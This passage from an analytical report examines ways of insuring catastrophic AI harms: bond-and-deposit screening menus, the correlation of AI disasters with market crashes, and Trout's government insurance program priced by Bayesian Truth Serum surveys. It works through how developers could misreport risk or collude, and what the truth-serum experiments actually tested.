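|---|---|---|---|
| None (full cover at 4.6%) | $46 million | $46 million | – |
| 40% | $26 million | $34 million | Both |
| 70% | $39 million | $52 million | Safe only |
| 95% | $49 million | $67 million | Neither |

Safe and risky developers separate only if the developer puts up between about 60% and 88% of the money itself. At 70%, investors are right to assume that a developer that deposits cash is safe, so competition among investors doesn't undo the separation. But the developer then puts up $700 million and investors only $300 million. Most of the arrangement is a forfeitable bond, which is the part that deters the risky developer.

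The menu also has the forfeitable bond's difficulty with rare harms. If the yearly risks are 0.001% and 0.1%, and investors charge ten times the expected loss in both cases, the developer's own share has to be between about 19.5% and 19.8%.

Several other conditions have to hold. The law has to require the cover, or a risky developer could avoid the choice by issuing nothing. The developer must not buy other cover for its share or borrow that share from a lender that would bear the loss. Both options need the same trigger, or a developer could protect its deposit by writing a trigger its own system would never set off.

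Offering developers different triggers could reward the more dangerous ones. Suppose developer A's system has a 1% chance each year of doing $5 billion of harm. Developer B's has only a 0.1% chance of doing any harm, but that harm would be $1 trillion. A regulator offers a discount of $30 million a year to any developer that pays the first $10 billion of its losses itself and sponsors a bond that pays only above that amount. Paying those losses would cost A an average of $50 million a year, so A declines. It would cost B an average of $10 million, so B accepts and looks safer, although its system does an average of $1 billion of harm a year and A's does $50 million.

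A high trigger shows only that the developer doesn't expect losses below it. To learn whether the developer expects the largest losses, the regulator would have to make it pay part of those too, which no developer could afford in a $1 trillion catastrophe.

### Losses that arrive in a market crash

Investors like ordinary catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes and earthquakes have little to do with the stock market. Reti and Weil acknowledge that an AI disaster large enough to trigger a bond would probably also make AI companies' shares fall sharply. The damage could spread far beyond specialist investors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites an estimate that, since ChatGPT launched, the leading AI-related companies have accounted for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

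Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but this could be expensive. Suppose an investor has a $100 million AI bond and expects AI shares to fall by 40% in a disaster. Offsetting the whole loss would take a $250 million bet against those shares. If there was no disaster and the shares rose by 10%, the investor would lose $25 million on the bet and earn only $10 million to $14 million from the coupon. Options that pay out only in a crash would limit this loss, but their sellers would want to be paid for taking on the same risk.

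Investors who didn't hedge would demand a higher coupon, and the increase could hide differences in safety. Suppose investors mind losing a dollar in a market crash twice as much as losing one at any other time. A large developer has a 1% yearly chance of a disaster, which would crash the market. A small developer has a 2% yearly chance of a disaster, which would barely affect the market. Investors would charge both about the same, although the small developer is twice as likely to have a disaster. A regulator that used the coupons as safety ratings would miss this difference unless it could separate the charge for expected losses from the extra charge for losing money in a crash.

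The bond would still pay out in a crash, as long as its collateral was in safe assets. This is an advantage over a mutual of AI developers, whose members might have to raise money for one another's losses just as their own shares collapsed. But a catastrophe bond pays only once. After a disaster, the surviving developers would need new cover and would have to buy it from investors who had just lost money on both bonds and shares.

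## A government insurer that pays for honest risk estimates

The worst AI disasters could cost more than developers, insurers and bond investors could pay together. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the American government agree in advance to pay for such disasters and charge developers for the protection. The government would base the charge on risk, which it would estimate by surveying experts, including the developers, and paying them for honest answers. If this worked, the government could learn what developers know without waiting for a catastrophe.

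### A fee for every training run

Trout's AI Disaster Insurance Program would be compulsory for any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of *effective compute*, which is the number of calculations adjusted for the efficiency of the training method. The developer would pay a fee for each such training run, and the government would pay the claims if the model later caused a covered disaster.

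The government once indemnified nuclear operators in a similar way, but it charged each plant a fixed rate per unit of maximum power, so an operator could reduce its fee only by building a smaller plant. Trout wants AI fees to reflect risk. A government agency would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do, and the estimate of how likely it is would come from the survey.

The first estimate is probably easier. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) argues that the government should make insurers price imaginary AI disasters, as it already does with terrorist attacks. For the second, Trout suggests questions such as how likely an AI trained with a given amount of compute is to cause a particular disaster within a set time.

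Suppose the agency puts the damage at $100 billion and the fee equals the damage multiplied by the estimated probability. A developer would pay $2 billion for a run with a 2% risk and $100 million for one with a 0.1% risk. As with Soares's apocalypse insurance, the agency couldn't infer a developer's risk from its willingness to pay, so it would have to rely on the survey.

Trout prefers this to Weil's near-miss damages partly because a developer would know the cost in advance and could see which risks to reduce. But if the estimates were too low, taxpayers would subsidise the riskiest developers. In a later call for research collaborators, Trout says "the critical challenge" is forecasting catastrophic risk well enough to set the premiums.

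The politics are also unfavorable. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) finds that a government backstop could absorb larger extreme losses than the private arrangements considered in the paper, but has the weakest political prospects in the near term because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent has said the government will not be a "liability shield" for AI laboratories.

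### How the truth serum scores an answer

A survey can't reward accuracy if nobody will know the right answer for decades, so Trout would use the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It scores each person's answers against other people's in four steps.

1. Each respondent chooses one answer from a list.
2. Each respondent predicts what percentage of the others will choose each answer.
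3. The organiser calculates the share of respondents who chose each answer, and the average share they predicted. The average is a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* predictions together and takes the *n*th root.
4. Each respondent receives the *information score* for the answer they chose:

ln (actual share / average predicted share)

If 20% of respondents choose an answer and the average prediction was 10%, everyone who chose it scores ln 2, or about 0.69. If only 5% choose it, they score −0.69. The organiser adds a second score for accurate predictions so that people make them carefully.

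The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, whether or not most people give them. It relies on people treating their own view as evidence about what others think. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) gives the example of exaggerating tax deductions. People who exaggerate tend to think the practice is more common than honest taxpayers do, so they should expect the average prediction to be too low. They should therefore expect to be rewarded for admitting that they exaggerate.

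Suppose the government asks 100 people whether AI models of a certain size carry a 2% risk or a 0.1% risk. Before seeing any evidence, everyone considers the two equally likely. If the risk is 2%, 60% of respondents will have seen alarming evidence, and if it is 0.1%, only 20% will have. An alarmed respondent therefore thinks there is a 75% chance that the risk is 2%, and predicts that half the group will answer 2%. A respondent who has seen nothing alarming predicts that a third will. If everyone else is honest, the scores are as follows.

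| Answer | Score if the risk is 2% | Score if the risk is 0.1% | Average an alarmed respondent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2%" | +0.34 | −0.59 | +0.11 |
| "0.1%" | −0.34 | +0.24 | −0.19 |

An alarmed respondent expects to score about 0.30 points more by being honest. Someone who isn't alarmed also expects to score more by honestly answering "0.1%". Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning it is each person's best choice as long as the others are honest.

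*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists four assumptions behind this result. Respondents share the same beliefs before seeing their own evidence. They are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter who holds which piece of evidence. Given the truth, one person's evidence provides no further information about another's. The group is so large that one answer barely changes the totals.

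AI experts don't fit these assumptions well. They read the same papers and rely on the same tests, and they often disagree about catastrophic risk because they started from different beliefs. Five developers have also seen things that 95 outsiders haven't, so the two groups are not interchangeable.

### The price of an honest answer

The method also assumes that respondents care about their answers only because of the payment. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) states this assumption for all methods that score people against one another, and notes that it excludes a diner who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more business. A developer whose answer affects its own fee also violates this assumption.

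Trout's first reply is to increase the payment for honesty until it outweighs the fee. In the example, suppose the fee depends on the average of all 100 answers. A developer that answers "2%" instead of "0.1%" raises the average by 0.019 percentage points, which adds $19 million to its fee. If the government pays *K* dollars per point, an alarmed developer will be honest only if

0.30 × *K* > $19 million

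so *K* has to be at least about $62 million. At that rate, an honest developer that was alarmed would expect to receive about $7 million, and a dishonest one would expect to owe $12 million. This is affordable for a scheme that collects fees of up to $2 billion per run. Independent experts couldn't risk owing millions for an unusual answer, but the government could pay them at a much lower rate, since they have no fee to avoid.

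The required payment rises quickly if the developer has more at stake. A developer that plans four runs in a year saves four times as much by lying. Developers may also worry that a high estimate will lead the government to block a release. If an honest answer raised the chance of a block by one percentage point, and the release would earn $7 billion, honesty would cost the developer another $70 million on average.

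With more than two possible answers, no payment removes the problem entirely. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, study experts who advise a city on flood barriers while owning land or having ties to builders. They prove that if the experts' reports affect the decision at all, no finite budget can guarantee that their private interests won't distort it, even when everyone later sees whether the flood came. An expert can shift an estimate slightly, say from 2% to 1.9%, and lose almost nothing in accuracy payments. When the city's spending depends on the average estimate, doubling either the budget or the number of experts roughly halves the distortion the theorem allows. Wüthrich and colleagues knew of no method that deals with such outside interests when nobody observes the outcome, as with the truth serum.

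Trout's second reply is to leave out a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. The developer then can't lower its fee by lying, but it can still raise its competitors' fees by exaggerating the risk. Trout presents this as an advantage because it gives developers a reason to break any agreement to understate the risk. The same incentive might also bias the estimates upward.

Developers could still gain by coordinating. If all five answered "0.1%" under the original rule, each would save $95 million per run, so a payment that deters one developer acting alone wouldn't deter the group. Trout proposes heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers. But five companies that answer a similar survey every year may not need an explicit agreement to coordinate, and investigators would struggle to show that a low estimate was dishonest.

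Repeating the survey can also weaken the reward for honesty. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) restates Prelec's warning that this reward shrinks towards zero when people already know how common each answer is. For this reason Trout would forbid participants from surveying experts themselves just before the government does. But anyone who knew the agency's damage estimate could work out last year's average answer from last year's fee. If this left everyone sure that the share answering "2%" would be either 48% or 52%, honesty would earn an alarmed respondent only 0.003 points.

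| Case | What lying saves a developer | Points that honesty earns | Payment needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer among 100 | $19 million | 0.30 | $62 million |
| Five developers lie together | $95 million each | 0.30 | $310 million |
| Everyone nearly knows the result | $19 million | 0.003 | $5.9 billion |
| The developer's answer alone sets its fee | $1.9 billion | 0.30 | $6.2 billion |
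| The developer has evidence nobody else has | $19 million | −0.83 | No payment works |

### A secret that only one developer knows

The last row of the table shows the most serious problem for separating safe developers from risky ones. Suppose a developer's private tests show that the risk is 2%, but the evidence available to everyone else looks reassuring. The developer expects only 20% of respondents to answer "2%", while the average prediction of that share will be about 36%. Its honest answer will score −0.59, and "0.1%" will score +0.24. If it answers honestly, it scores 0.83 points lower, which loses it about $52 million at $62 million per point, and it also pays the higher fee. Raising the payment per point would make lying more profitable.

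The truth serum works well when many people each hold part of the evidence. A developer with missing test results, like the risky one in the first example, has evidence that nobody else has. An expert who knows that few colleagues share their concerns could face the same penalty for saying so.

Trout's sample question covers any AI trained with a given amount of compute, so a careful developer and a reckless one would pay the same fee for runs of the same size. The government could ask about each developer separately, but outsiders who hadn't seen the test results would give both the same estimate. If the risky developer alone reported a 2% risk, its fee would be only $19 million higher than the safe developer's, although it imposes $1.9 billion more in expected harm. Excluding the developer's own answer from the fee calculation would remove even that difference. If its answer set the whole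 fee, the fee would be correct, but the government would have to pay billions for an honest answer.

Trout argues that one advantage of the survey is that developers can report what their secrets imply about risk without revealing the secrets. Anthropic, for example, could have answered a multiple-choice question without disclosing any of the evidence it redacted from METR's report on its research speed-up. But an official who receives an answer of "2%" can't tell whether it came from a thorough test or a guess. METR's evaluators could at least read the evidence and judge it.

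### What the experiments tested

Trout cites Weaver and Prelec's experiments as support but calls for more tests. In the first, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. With no special incentive, people claimed to recognise 20% of the invented items. When the researchers paid 10 cents for every item recognised, the figure rose to 42%. When they also promised $25 to the third of participants with the highest truth-serum scores, it fell to 14%.

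Weaver and Prelec deliberately made honesty pay more than lying. Someone who claimed to recognise everything would have gained about $4.17, while an honest person could expect $8.33. The experiment therefore shows that the method can overcome a small temptation to lie, but not that it would work on a company with $19 million at stake and staff who could analyse the formula.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and concluded that policymakers shouldn't use them yet. In most tests of the truth serum, researchers told people that honesty would pay, without explaining the scoring. Answers usually became more honest, but perhaps only because people believed the researchers. In one experiment, Weaver and Prelec instead gave 27 people no explanation and showed them the payment after each answer. False claims became less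 common as the survey went on, so people seem to have learned from the payments themselves.

Other results are less encouraging. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues with a related method, in which people played repeatedly and soon coordinated on false answers that paid better. Their reports were less truthful than those of people who received a flat fee. The game was unusually easy to manipulate, but developers would also be playing repeatedly, for much more money. In another study, in which experts forecast energy prices, a prediction that oil prices in Australia would rise by 26% to 50% would have scored negatively while the ranges just below and just above it scored well, which no sensible measure of accuracy would produce.

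The method also can't correct sincere mistakes. In Weaver and Prelec's second experiment, 54% of people paid by truth-serum score claimed to recognise "interjunction", an invented term that resembles "interjection", probably because they believed it was real. If most AI experts were similarly mistaken about a safety test, they would earn high scores for agreeing with each other, and an overconfident developer would get a low fee without lying.

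Lehmann suggests looking for simpler methods and finds promising evidence for *reciprocal scoring*, in which forecasters earn more for predicting another group's median forecast. In a trial with 1,284 people, forecasts made under this method were nearly as accurate as those made when payment depended on real outcomes. But Lehmann doubts that experts would reveal private information this way, because the other group's median probably won't reflect what only those experts know.

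### Returning the fees as research money

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research through *quadratic financing*, a matching formula. Developers would contribute to the projects they chose, and the government would top up each project's funding to the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gave a project $100 million, the government would add nothing. If four developers gave $25 million each, the total would be (4 × √25)², or $400 million, so the government would add $300 million.

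The formula favors research that helps several developers. Without it, each developer would prefer that the others pay for such research. The formula also gives a single developer a reason to send its $100 million through four donors that appear to be separate, so Trout would add safeguards against fraud and collusion.
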